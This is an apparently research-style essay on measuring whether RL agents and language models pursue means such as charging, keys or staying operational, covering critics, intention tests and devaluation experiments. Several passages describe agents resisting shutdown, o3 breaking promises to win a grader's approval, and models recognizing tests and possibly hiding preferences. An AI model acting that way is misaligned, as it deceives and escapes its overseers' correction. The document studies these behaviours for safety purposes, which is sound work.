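In these examples, the two columns add up to the total only because no robot uses both means on one trip. Suppose the robot must charge and then fetch the key before it can deliver. The parcel is three moves away, so the starting value is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. The charger is one move away and worth 9, so the value through the charger is 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The key is two moves away and worth 10, so the value through the key is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. Each figure counts all of the value, so together they add up to 16.2, twice the starting value.

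MAXQ's parts add up because they are successive stretches of time that never overlap. Value through a means can also be made to add up by sorting trips into those that pass through only the charger, only the key, both, or neither. But the number of groups doubles with each new means, so ten means would require 1,024. It is simpler to let the figures overlap, like the percentages of a firm's customers who buy each of its products.

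A high value through a means does not show that the robot needs that means. The lamp lights whenever the robot charges, so for a robot that always charges, the value through the lamp is also 9. Telling the lamp from the charge requires an intervention. Nor would the robot lose 9 without the charger, since it could fetch the key instead and still earn 9.

Any error in the critic's estimates also carries over into the split. Just after the lock changes, the value through the key is still 0.9 × 10 = 9 for a robot that fetches it, although the 10 is now wrong. An observer can see that the robot's value depends on holding the key, which is a useful place to start looking, but can't see that the key has stopped working.

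### Who chooses the means

Every method here needs a list of subtasks or means, and so far people have mostly written that list themselves. Dietterich leaves the programmer to specify the subtasks and hopes later research will automate this. *Learning Hidden Subgoals under Temporal Ordering Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* tries to find subgoals that nobody has specified. It points out that earlier methods for detecting important states may not distinguish a real subgoal from the states around it. In the warehouse, for example, the last metre of floor before the charger might score as highly as the charger.

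An agent could instead supply its own list. In the framework that Murphy describes, the agent selects a goal, pursues it and decides when it has finished, with a penalty for declaring success wrongly. Its choices would be good evidence of what it is trying to reach, but they might be hard to interpret, since a goal can be an unnamed region of the agent's internal state. The division into goals also depends on the designers. Murphy notes that unless they add a preference about how long goals should last, the agent may finish one at every step or never finish any.

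For an overseer worried about means that serve almost any goal, the obvious ones to list are Bostrom's: resources, access and staying operational. The overseer can list them before anyone knows which rewards the agent will pursue. Each must be defined as an event that a program can detect, and some definitions work much better than others.

Resources need a threshold, such as the battery passing 80% or the robot picking up a second key. The threshold should be one the agent has not yet crossed, because the formula credits only what follows a new arrival. A second key has the same problem as the lamp. If the robot always collects two keys before delivering, the formula credits all of its parcel value to the second key, even if one would have been enough.

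Having a means of access and using it should be separate events, such as holding a key and opening the door, or obtaining a password and logging in. After the lock changes, the robot can still pick up the key but can no longer open the door, so a record of both events shows, the first time the robot tries the door, that the key no longer works.

Staying operational is the hardest subgoal to write down as an event, because it is a condition that persists. If the event is "still running after the next move", nearly all future reward comes after it for every agent, so the figure is uninformative. A better choice is an event that should not happen if the overseers' plan is carried out. Suppose they plan to switch the robot off at six o'clock and its state includes the time. The value through "still running at one minute past six" should be 0. A positive figure would mean that the critic predicts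 reward after the planned shutdown, either because it has not learned about the plan or because it has learned that the robot tends to avoid being switched off.

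## The case for finding means by intervention

For a robot that always charges before delivering, the value through the lamp equals the value through the charger, and more trips would not reveal a difference. The two values differ only on trips the robot never makes, such as one with a lit lamp and a flat battery.

On this view, whether something is a means depends on what would happen if things were different, so a tally of expected events cannot establish it. An observer has to change something and see what follows, either in the real warehouse or in a model of which events cause which.

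### Guaranteeing an outcome

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a definition. An agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that other action just as good. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

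The definition counts means as intended outcomes. In another example, a robot fetching coffee acquires beans, operates the espresso machine and resists attempts to switch it off before the coffee is ready. It intends all three, because if someone guaranteed any one of them, the robot could skip that step and still fetch the coffee. Staying operational counts as one of these steps, even though it is hard to define as an event.

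To apply the definition to the warehouse robot, suppose it can also go straight to the delivery bay. Without a charge or a key, the delivery fails and the episode ends with no reward. Charging first is worth 9. The observer calculates what going straight would be worth if a particular outcome were certain.

| Outcome guaranteed when the robot goes straight | Value of going straight | As good as charging? |
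|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | No |
| Lamp lit | 0 | No |
| Battery charged | 10 | Yes |
| Parcel delivered on the second move | 9 | Yes |

When the robot is guaranteed a charge, it delivers on its first move and earns the full 10, so it intended to charge. When the lamp is guaranteed to be lit, the robot still earns nothing, so it did not intend to light the lamp.

The result depends on which alternative action charging is compared with. Sweeping is worth 9, as much as charging, even with no outcome guaranteed, so an observer who compared charging only with sweeping would find no intended outcomes. The definition therefore includes a set of alternatives that the agent could have chosen, and the observer has to decide which ones to include.

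### Several means at once

Guaranteeing one outcome is not always enough. Ward and colleagues imagine that Alice gives to charity to help people, to look good to her friends and to get a tax deduction, and that she would keep her money if she got only one of these benefits. They therefore let the observer guarantee several outcomes together. But donating also signs Alice up for a newsletter, and the three benefits plus the newsletter would pass the test too. To exclude the newsletter, they accept only *minimal* sets, which fail the test if the observer removes any outcome.

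Write π for the agent's policy, π′ for the alternative, Y for the set of outcomes and U for the agent's total reward. The agent intends the outcomes in Y if

E[ U under π ] ≤ E[ U under π′, with Y fixed as it would be under π ]

and no smaller part of Y satisfies the inequality.

Suppose the delivery bay now requires both a charge and a key. Charging, fetching the key and delivering is worth 8.1. Going straight to the bay is worth 0 if the observer guarantees only the charge or only the key, and 10 if the observer guarantees both. Guaranteeing the lamp as well leaves the value at 10, so the minimal set is the charge and the key.

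Finding minimal sets takes a lot of computation. Twenty candidate outcomes form more than a million sets, and Ward and colleagues accept that checking them all is infeasible in practice.

They apply the same rule to circumstances. In their example of a video recommender, a user sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which adds to the watch time the system is trying to maximize. The system does not intend the extra watch time on those nights, because the same thing would have happened whatever it recommended. Similarly, if a night worker sometimes charges the robot's battery, the robot does not intend the charge on those nights.

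### Paths from the decision to the reward

An observer can rule out some candidates by drawing a diagram with an arrow from each event to the events it directly affects. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a path of arrows runs from its decision, through that outcome, to its reward. Such a path runs through the charge. An arrow also runs from the charge to the lamp, but none leaves the lamp, so the robot cannot intend to light it.

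They also prove a converse. For any diagram with such a path, there is some task with that diagram in which an agent intends the outcome. The path alone does not show that a particular agent intends it. For example, such a path runs through the key, but a robot that always charges does not intend to fetch the key.

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) had already used the same condition to define an *instrumental control incentive*. They imagine an agent that could choose how its decision affects one variable without changing the decision's other effects. The agent has this incentive on the variable if that choice would matter to the expected reward under every optimal policy.

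Everitt and colleagues' main example is a system that is rewarded for clicks on the posts it recommends. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It might show posts that provoke strong emotions if emotional users are easier to predict. They suggest rewarding the system instead for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user's original preferences would predict, so that changing the user's opinions would earn no reward.

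The incentive is a property of the task, so it can differ from what a particular agent intends. In the warehouse, sweeping is as good as charging, and a robot that sweeps gains nothing from a full battery. The task therefore creates no instrumental control incentive on charging, although a robot that does charge intends to charge. Designers can look for incentives before they build anything, but an overseer who already has an agent needs to know what that agent intends. Both approaches require knowing which events cause which, and Everitt and colleagues note that their diagrams cannot show which of two incentives is stronger.

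### Tests on trained agents

Observers often cannot read an agent's beliefs about what causes what. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural version of the definition, in which an agent intends an outcome if it acts differently when the observer fixes that outcome. They prove that the two versions agree if the agent responds optimally to every possible intervention and prefers its policy to an alternative only when the policy earns strictly more.

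They apply the behavioural version to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which an agent must collect a coin. In the standard levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end. When experimenters placed the coin in front of an agent trained on these levels, the agent kept heading for the end. Getting the coin was therefore not a sufficient reason for its policy. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, collected the coin wherever it was and stopped going to the end when the coin was in front of it. By the definition, this agent intended to get the coin.

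Ward and colleagues also tested GPT-4. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, the model told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, the model recommended aspirin. By the definition, the model intended its first answer to make the user seek help.

To test for a means, the researchers told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana" and explained that the user would do so only after saying "monkey". The model first tried to get the user to say "monkey" and then, once the user had said it, to say "banana". The test confirmed a means the researchers already knew, since they had told the model about it. The conversations were also illustrative and did not measure how often GPT-4 behaves this way. A follow-up, *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024), uses the definition to build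 benchmarks, including one for instrumentally useful outcomes, and concludes that language models can show consistent intentions.

One result shows how an intervention can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make C-4. Taken literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that naming C-4 may have made the model recognize what the text was about, in which case the definition gives the wrong answer. Or it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm, and the original intention may have been real. Either way, the added sentence changed more than the user's knowledge. Similarly, a warehouse worker who charges the robot's battery by hand could also change its route by standing in its way.

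The theory covers only one decision, but choosing a whole policy counts as one. The assumption that the agent responds optimally is harder to satisfy. Suppose the lock on the delivery bay has just changed, and a robot that normally fetches the key still has its old values. If someone handed it the key, it would go straight to the door. Its behaviour would change, so by this test it intended to get the key. That is correct given its outdated values, but the test does not show that the key no longer works. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) makes the broader criticism that behavioural measures depend on how researchers formalize goals and agents, and assume that goals can be listed in advance.

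### Cutting the link

Guaranteeing outcomes separates the charge from the lamp but not means from ends, because the robot intends both the charge and the delivery. People's choices raise the same problem. Marklund and colleagues describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream and cannot tell whether she enjoys vegetables or eats them as a means to something else. It would help to know whether she would still choose them if they led to nothing else.

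The overseer can answer the same question for the robot with the test for terminalized value, which is to break the link between a means and its reward. The overseer leaves the charger working but blocks the way from it to the delivery bay. A robot that charges only to deliver should stop charging once it learns about the block. If it keeps charging, the charger's value may be terminalized.

The overseer has to check that the charger earns no reward of its own and has no other use, and also rule out idle and random visits. If every other action is worth 0 too, the robot may visit the charger because it has nothing better to do, so the test needs a rewarding alternative such as sweeping. A robot that still explores will also make some random visits, whose number the overseer can estimate by counting visits to an equally distant spot that has never led to a reward.

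*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports a simple version of this test on a language-model agent. The agent moved around a grid and reliably collected a key to open a door that blocked its way to the goal. After the researchers removed the door, the key was useless but still systematically influenced the agent. This resembles terminalized value, but the model may have learned from its training text that keys are usually worth picking up. Testing whether the attraction survives many trips on which the key does nothing would help separate these explanations.

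### The critic's errors after the cut

An overseer with access to the critic can also watch its *TD error*, the difference between the target of an update and the old estimate. A reward-split critic has one error for each term. For parcels it is

δ_parcels = p + γ V_parcels(s′) − V_parcels(s)

and the error for cleaning has the same form. Millidge, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Bases*, propose that animals use separate errors like these to learn the values of different rewards, such as food and water.

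Suppose the robot charges, finds the way to the bay blocked, and the episode ends. The charger was worth (10, 0), so the errors are

(0 + 0.9 × 0 − 10, 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0) = (−10, 0)

The critic predicted a parcel reward that did not come. The overseer has to look at the move out of the charger to see this error. The move into the charger produces no error on the first trip because the critic has not yet revised the charger's value.

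An unsplit critic would be just as useful in this case, since its error would also be −10. The split helps if the means serves more than one reward. Suppose another robot always charges, then delivers or sweeps with equal probability, so its charger is worth (5, 4.5). If the overseer blocks only the way to the delivery bay, the errors on leaving the charger initially average −5 for parcels and 0 for cleaning. An unsplit critic's error would also average −5, but it would not show which reward was missing.

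The change in the error over repeated visits is more informative than the first error. The first robot's parcel error should shrink towards 0 as the critic learns about the block. If the error stays near −10, the critic is not learning from the visits, perhaps because it cannot distinguish this charger from one that still leads to deliveries. If the error falls to 0 but the robot keeps coming back, an outdated estimate for the charger cannot explain the visits.

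### Devaluation and contingency tests in animals

Psychologists have long used similar tests to find out whether an animal acts for a reward. *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* describes two standard procedures. In *contingency degradation*, an animal learns to press a lever for food, and then the experimenters provide the food whether or not it presses. Animals typically press less after this change. The procedure is very close to the test that Ward and colleagues propose, because the animal is guaranteed the food even if it does something else. In *outcome devaluation*, an animal learns to press a lever for one reward and pull a chain for another. The experimenters then make one of the rewards less attractive, for example by letting the animal eat its fill of it.

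Some contingency tests go further and make the response prevent the reward. This is closer to cutting the link between the charger and the parcel, because the action no longer leads to what the animal wanted.

Experimenters usually run the devaluation test without delivering any reward. As *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* explains, this stops the animal from learning anything new about the action during the test. If the animal keeps responding, researchers conclude that it acts from habit, regardless of the outcome's current value. Many studies have found that actions do not become habits even after extensive training.

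A good test also has a control for general loss of appetite. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice pressed a lever to earn one flavour of a liquid food. They had 45 minutes of access to that flavour before one test and to a different flavour before another, and ate similar amounts both times. Mice with limited training pressed significantly less after eating the flavour they had earned, which suggests that they had been pressing to get it.

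These tests can make an animal look more rigid than it is. Rigoli describes an experiment in which hungry rats learned to press a lever for food. In a later test, when pressing produced no food, rats that had just eaten their fill pressed as often as hungry ones. When pressing produced food again, the full rats stopped after a few trials. They had eaten this food only when hungry, so they had not yet learned that it was less attractive when they were full. Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, warn that incomplete devaluation leads researchers to mistake goal-directed actions for habits. An overseer could make the same mistake with a robot that had not yet learned that the way to the bay was blocked.

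The opposite error is also possible. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports that the test missed habits in people. So an agent that stops seeking a means after one kind of cut may still fail a different test.

Continuing to act is also weak evidence that the agent values the means, because a habit can persist without any value attached to its result. The sugar-water experiment by Parkinson and colleagues avoided this problem because the rats got the lever only at the end. They had no old habit of pressing for the cue, so the cue must have been attractive to them. An overseer could cut the link and then put the charger behind a new button. If the robot learned to press the button just to charge, habit would be a poor explanation.

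Like the lamp, the cue in that experiment was a signal and did not cause the sugar to arrive. An overseer looking for misplaced value should therefore test the lamp too, even after showing that it is not a means.

### Preferences and beliefs in language models

Language models make some of these tests easier, because researchers can ask them to compare situations or change what they believe. *Utility Engineering*, which fitted value functions to models' preferences in 20 small scenarios, included a check with unrealistic links between situations, such as working hard making a promotion less likely. The fit was much worse with these links, which the researchers took as further evidence that the models value some situations as means.

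But a model with fixed preferences could produce the same result. Suppose a promotion is worth 10 and no promotion is worth 0. If hard work leads to promotion 70% of the time and slacking off 20% of the time, then as means, hard work is worth 7 and slacking off is worth 2. A model that always valued them at 7 and 2 would fit these realistic links perfectly, even if it valued hard work for its own sake. If the probabilities were swapped, the correct values would be 2 and 7, and the fixed preferences would fit badly. A model that valued hard work only as a means would switch to 2 and 7 on learning of the swap and still fit well. The study therefore shows that models' preferences match the usual links between situations, but not that they would change if a link broke.

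In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) changed models' beliefs directly to test whether training leads models to pursue the approval of the *grader*, the automated process that scores their answers, instead of what users or developers want. They trained two copies of each model on invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos, that presented opposite claims as fact. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task no matter what, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other learned the reverse. The documents described only what the grader and the leadership prefer, so the models could not simply copy other models' behaviour.

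Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, and had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. The researchers compared an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
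|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Under the second belief, breaking the promise still gets the task done but no longer earns the grader's approval. The late version mostly kept its promise in this condition, which suggests that finishing the task had largely been a means to approval. Obedience to the leadership cannot explain the change, because the model believed that its leadership wanted the task finished. A second test, about whether to falsify a report, gave a similar result.

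The researchers found the same trend in harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Across four stages of the o3 run and 14 sets of tasks, models increasingly followed the grader over users, leadership or a fictional EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that did not involve the grader. The method also detected a change after training that rewarded cheating on coding tests. On one style choice, that training increased the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 percentage points in the open model gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

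None of this shows whether the grader's approval is itself a means or an end. A model might value approval for its own sake, or seek it to avoid being modified and so protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues say their measure does not distinguish the two, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards while it is watching. Telling them apart would require convincing a model that the grader's verdict could no longer affect its training or anything else it cared about. A model that sought approval only as a means would then have no reason to keep seeking it.

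A negative result would be hard to interpret. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training method many times before the results were reliable. A model that showed no change might therefore not have absorbed the new belief, like the rats that did not yet know their food had lost its appeal. The researchers avoided stating the grader's preferences in the prompt partly because capable models can recognize such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. Future models might also recognize implanted beliefs and hide the preferences that the test is meant to reveal.

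## Whether terminalized value sits in the critic, the policy or the reward

Cutting the link between a means and its reward can show that an agent still seeks the means, but not which part of the agent is responsible. The critic may still assign the means an outdated value, the policy may favor actions that lead to it regardless of the critic's estimate, or the reward function may reward it directly. Researchers disagree about which is most likely. This matters because a more detailed critic helps only if the misplaced value is in the critic.

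### How a critic loses unsupported value

Suppose some of the values in a critic's table are too high or too low. The correct values satisfy the Bellman equation, so subtracting them from the TD update removes the reward and leaves a rule for the errors alone. On average, each visit to a state s changes its error like this:

error(s) ← (1 − η) × error(s) + η γ × E[ error(s′) ]

Each update moves a state's error towards the next state's error multiplied by the discount factor γ. If γ is 0.9 and the largest error is 10, no target can be off by more than 9 on average. In a predictable environment with a learning rate of 1, updating every state once therefore reduces the largest error to 9 or less. A second round reduces it to 8.1 or less, and after 22 rounds it is below 1. If outcomes vary by chance, the estimates still settle at the correct values, but the learning rate has to shrink over time.

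The errors shrink most slowly if the agent goes round in a loop, because each state's value is then updated from another state's false value. Halving the errors can take 693 rounds of updates with a discount of 0.999, and without a discount they could last forever. But if every episode ends, the errors gradually disappear even without a discount, because the value after the last step is always 0.

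The rule applies separately to each estimate in a reward-split critic, so splitting the critic doesn't change the speed of the correction. False value lasts only if something interferes with that correction. The agent may stop visiting the state, like the robot that settles on sweeping and never returns to the charger. The designers may freeze the critic's weights, as they usually do when training ends. The critic may also be a neural network that generalizes badly.

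Bad generalization can preserve false value even while the agent keeps visiting the state and learning from it. Suppose fallen shelving blocks the way from the charger on one day in ten. The robot's camera shows the shelving, but the network has not learned to take it into account. Blocked days push the charger's estimated value down and open days push it back up, so the estimate settles around 0.9 × 10 = 9. On a blocked day the correct value is 0, but the estimate could stay near 9 through years of visits.

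### An agent that gathered too many keys

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gives a clear example of an agent that overvalues a means. In the game Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys in a maze and uses them to open chests. Each chest uses up one key, and only opening chests earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless.

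In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. The detours earned nothing and delayed the remaining reward. Sometimes the agent spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory, shown in the top right corner of the screen. It already had those keys, so their usefulness for opening chests can't explain why it pursued the pictures.

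This fits the definition of terminalized value, because the agent sought surplus keys that no longer led to any reward. But it is a mild case, because collecting every key was sensible during training, when each one could open a chest. The agent also could not learn during the test, so the result does not show that it would keep seeking surplus keys after many encounters with useless ones.

Chests were the only source of reward, so a reward-split critic would have had one column and been the same as an ordinary critic. It would have recorded any false value attached to a surplus key as expected reward from chests.

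A more basic problem is that the critic does not choose the agent's moves. The agent learned by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that trains an actor (the policy) and a critic together. The critic helps to train the actor, but the agent would still have gathered the keys if the critic had been deleted before the test. So by the time of the test the tendency to gather keys was in the policy, whatever role the critic had played in training.

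### An actor and a critic that learned different things

The policy and the critic can make different mistakes. Langosco and colleagues showed this in the game CoinRun, where an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level ignores a coin placed elsewhere.

They first examined the critic, using 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than anywhere else, and the coin made no discernible difference. They also calculated how sensitive the estimate was to each pixel, and found that the wall at the end of the level mattered at least as much as the coin.

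Langosco and colleagues next let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, so an agent following the critic would have stopped there or come back. The actor instead kept moving right and passed through the wall all 114 times it got there. The critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. They call the actor's goal a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The actor and critic shared most of their image-processing network, so sharing a network does not guarantee that they generalize alike.

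*Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an effect, which Byrnes calls "Finders Keepers", that may explain the critic's half of this. Once something predicts a reward accurately, the prediction errors disappear and learning stops, so whatever predicted the reward first keeps the credit. The coin was worth 10 and always stood beside the wall. A critic that adds one weight for the coin and one for the wall would predict the reward perfectly with weights of 10 and 0, 0 and 10, or 5 and 5, and nothing in training would favour one set over another.

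The wall accompanied the reward but did not help the agent get it, so it resembles the warehouse robot's lamp more than its charger. CoinRun therefore does not show where a terminalized means would be. It does show that inferring the policy's goal from the critic can give the wrong answer, at least in situations that training did not cover.

### A habit that an accurate critic leaves alone

A policy can also keep seeking a useless means after the critic has corrected its estimate. PPO makes an action more likely if its outcome is better than the critic's estimate and less likely if it is worse. The difference is the *advantage*, which for a single step is the TD error, r + γ V(s′) − V(s).

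Suppose the shelving falls, the robot always goes to the charger, and the critic has learned that both the charger and the starting position are now worth 0. The advantage of charging is 0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0 = 0. Charging turns out just as the critic predicted, so training doesn't push the policy away from it.

To improve, the robot has to try something other than charging. If it sweeps once in every hundred episodes, its starting position is worth 0.01 × 9 = 0.09. Sweeping then has an advantage of 9 − 0.09 = 8.91 and charging has an advantage of −0.09, so the policy gradually shifts towards sweeping. In the meantime, the robot keeps going to the charger, even though every column of a reward-split critic correctly values the charger at 0. An overseer who looked only at the critic would conclude that the robot no longer pursued charging.

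### Training with surplus keys

If the agent overvalues keys because it has never encountered a useless one, the obvious remedy is to include levels with useless keys in training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measures how many of these levels an agent needs. In its version of Keys and Chests, an ordinary level has 3 keys and 10 chests, and a surplus-key level has 10 keys and 3 chests. Each chest earns 1 point. An episode lasts at most 128 steps, so an agent that spends too long on keys can run out of time for chests.

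Domain randomization, the standard method, trains on a fixed mixture of levels. In Keys and Chests, the agents still overvalued keys unless surplus-key levels made up at least about 10% of the mixture. A 1% share was not enough, even though it would have given each agent roughly 4 million of its 400 million training steps in those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain why. Suppose each level is scored from 0 to 1. An agent that does perfectly in ordinary levels and fails completely in the rare ones falls short of the best possible average by at most the share of rare levels, or 0.01 if they make up 1% of the mixture. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average may therefore produce this agent. Training also puts little pressure on the agent to avoid detours. With the study's discount of 0.999, a ten-step detour reduces the reward still to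 come by only about 1%, unless the agent runs out of time.

The alternative is to train mainly on levels with high *regret*, the difference between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that wastes time on keys has high regret in surplus-key levels, so the training method selects more of those levels. The researchers tested two such methods. One stores high-regret levels and replays them. The other, called ACCEL, also makes small changes to the stored levels to create new ones. With exact regret, ACCEL prevented the problem at every nonzero surplus-key share they tried, down to 0.001%.

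Calculating exact regret meant checking 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and chests for each level, which would be impractical in most real tasks. The researchers therefore also tried estimating regret by comparing the agent's latest score with its best score so far on that level. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with this estimate did worse than domain randomization. The estimate can fail when, for example, the agent has never opened more than one of a level's three chests. Its best and latest scores are then both 1, so its estimated regret is 0 although its true regret is about 2, and the training method discards a level the agent badly needs to train on.

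Training on the right levels can correct both the actor and the critic, so the designers don't need to know which was at fault. But they must be able to create those levels and reward the agent correctly in them. If the mixture contained no surplus-key levels, ACCEL could succeed only if its changes could turn ordinary levels into surplus-key ones.

Neither study used a reward-split critic or reported what the critic predicted for surplus keys, so we don't know whether the critic overvalued keys as well. Researchers could test this using red and blue chests with a separate reward term for each. If the critic's value estimate for red chests rose as the agent approached a useless key, the error would be at least partly in the critic, and the split would show which reward the false value was attached to. If both estimates stayed flat while the agent fetched the key, the error would be in the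 policy. The experiment would need little compute, since one domain-randomization run took about an hour on a single processor.

### When the reward pays for the means

Even a perfect critic and a perfect policy will favour a means if the reward function pays for it. Marklund and colleagues call this fault the *conflation* of reward and value. Written out, their weighted mixture of the two is:

c r̂ + k = (1 − β) r + β V*

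Here r is the true reward, r̂ is the faulty one and V* is the value of each state under the best policy. The numbers c and k only rescale and shift the faulty reward, which does not change the best policy.

Adding numbers to the three-state example from Marklund and colleagues shows how small β can be. Suppose the terminal state gives a reward of 100 and an agent trying to leave the common state succeeds on 1% of its steps. Their paper ranks policies by average reward per step, with no discount. Only differences between values matter, so the table sets the common state's value to 0.

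| | Common state | Instrumental state | Terminal state |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 100 |
| Value under the best policy | 0 | 97.1 | 99.0 |
| Faulty reward with β = 3% | 0 | 1.9 | 100.0 |

The instrumental state is worth nearly as much as the terminal state because it leads there with certainty in one step. Adding 3% of its value to its reward raises that reward from −1 to 1.9. An agent that stays there collects 1.9 per step in faulty reward, while one that keeps returning to the terminal state averages 1.0. An agent maximizing the faulty reward would therefore stay, earning a true reward of −1 per step instead of the 0.97 that the best policy earns. In this example, staying becomes the better choice under the faulty reward when β is just over 2%.

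Conflation can arise when a system learns its reward function from people's choices, since people may favour the charger only because they expect a parcel to follow. In the extreme case where the learned reward equals the value function, the terminal reward in the three-state example does not have to be large. With a 1% chance of leaving the common state, a terminal reward above about 1.01 is enough to make the agent stay in the instrumental state forever.

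Marklund and colleagues describe a similar case that occurred in practice, in a 2018 study by Ibarz and colleagues where agents learned to play Atari games from learned reward functions. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent has to use a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward favoured the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed there indefinitely. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their exact definition is probably too strict for cases like this, where the learned reward is unlikely to be a neat mixture of the true reward and value.

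They also describe how conflation could make an agent avoid shutdown. Suppose people want the agent to shut down, so the learned reward favours steps towards shutdown. The agent can keep collecting that reward only while it is running, so it may repeat those steps without ever finishing. Bostrom's argument, by contrast, concerns agents that keep running because it helps them reach another goal.

A reward-split critic would make such a fault look legitimate. If one of the agent's reward terms was "human approval", the critic would list the value of standing on the ladder under that term. The estimate would be accurate, because the agent does receive that reward, so comparing predictions with outcomes would not expose the fault. Designers would have to inspect the reward function and ask why standing on a ladder earns any reward.

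If the warehouse robot keeps training after the way from the charger is blocked, an overseer can distinguish the three faults by watching what happens over many visits:

| Location of the fault | Reward at the charger | Critic's value for the charger | Robot's visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critic | 0 | High at first, then falls | Decline as the policy learns from the corrected value |
| Policy | 0 | Already about 0 | Continue until the robot finds something better |
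| Reward | Above 0 | Stays high and is correct | Continue, and training reinforces them |

The table applies only if the critic can distinguish the blocked charger from a working one. Several faults can also occur together, since a faulty reward trains the critic and the critic trains the policy.

### Whether learned agents separate means from ends

All this assumes that an agent's means and ends are distinct enough for one to turn into the other, which Byrnes's account of desire gives reason to doubt. *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* defines a desire as anything that leads an agent to do one thing rather than another, from wanting to get out of debt to craving a cigarette. A simple learning process keeps adjusting how desirable each thing is to match the total reward that follows. It might, for example, give credit to whatever the agent was thinking about when an unexpected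 reward arrived. Each thing ends up with a single desirability score, which doesn't show whether the agent wants it for itself or for what it leads to.

However, the agents Byrnes has in mind also learn to predict the immediate reward at each step, as the game-playing system MuZero does. Such an agent can at least roughly separate means from ends by counting anything with high predicted value but no predicted immediate reward as a means, and anything with a predicted immediate reward as an end. Both predictions are learned, so either could be wrong.

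Aronowitz argues that values also survive in how people divide up their options. Hamza, an imaginary shopper who cares about birds, chooses between single-pane and double-pane windows. He knows that a window's coating matters more to birds, but he never sorts the windows by coating. Aronowitz considers him ambivalent, because he cares about birds in one sense and not in another. If so, his misplaced value could sit in how he divides up his options, a possibility left out when we ask only whether it is in the critic, the policy or the reward. Aronowitz accepts that this doesn't apply to some artificial agents, such as a maze-solver whose designers chose its description of the maze to suit its reward.

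Neither argument undermines the link-cutting test, because the test doesn't require the agent to label its goals or have a clean boundary between them. Even if the agent's desires are entangled, there is a definite answer to whether, and how much, it keeps seeking the means once the link is cut.

The test is harder to set up if the agent's own thoughts can earn reward. Byrnes suggests that a person who is low on salt gets some reward just from planning to eat a salty cracker, and that an AGI may need something similar because real feedback will be rare. If an experimenter broke the link between a means and its outcome, such an agent might still earn reward from thinking about the means. That reward would then explain why the agent kept seeking the means.

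### Language models and critics

Many current language models are trained without a critic, so they have no critic to split. PPO was once the standard method for training language models with reinforcement learning, and its critic was typically a second copy of the model that output a single number. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) reports that the field has since shifted towards critic-free methods such as group relative policy optimization (GRPO). *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) attributes this shift to the memory and compute that critics require, and to researchers' judgment that critics' estimates were too unreliable to justify using those resources.

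GRPO has the model write several answers to the same question and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four answers score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.5, so the first two have an advantage of 0.5 and the others −0.5. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. Designers could split the reward into terms, such as correctness and style, and compare the answers on each. But these comparisons would describe whole answers and would not show the model's estimate of future reward partway through one, such as when it obtained a password.

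Some researchers are using critics again, and *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports that training with them takes fewer samples. But these critics may not be much help to an overseer looking for instrumental subgoals. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) finds that PPO critics can tell one answer from another but fail to track changes in value within an answer, which is where a subgoal would show up. Venkatraman and colleagues got the best results in all four of their experiments by giving critics information hidden from the model, such as the solved grid of a Sudoku puzzle. The critic's estimate then reflects information the model lacks, which makes it weaker evidence of what the model expects.

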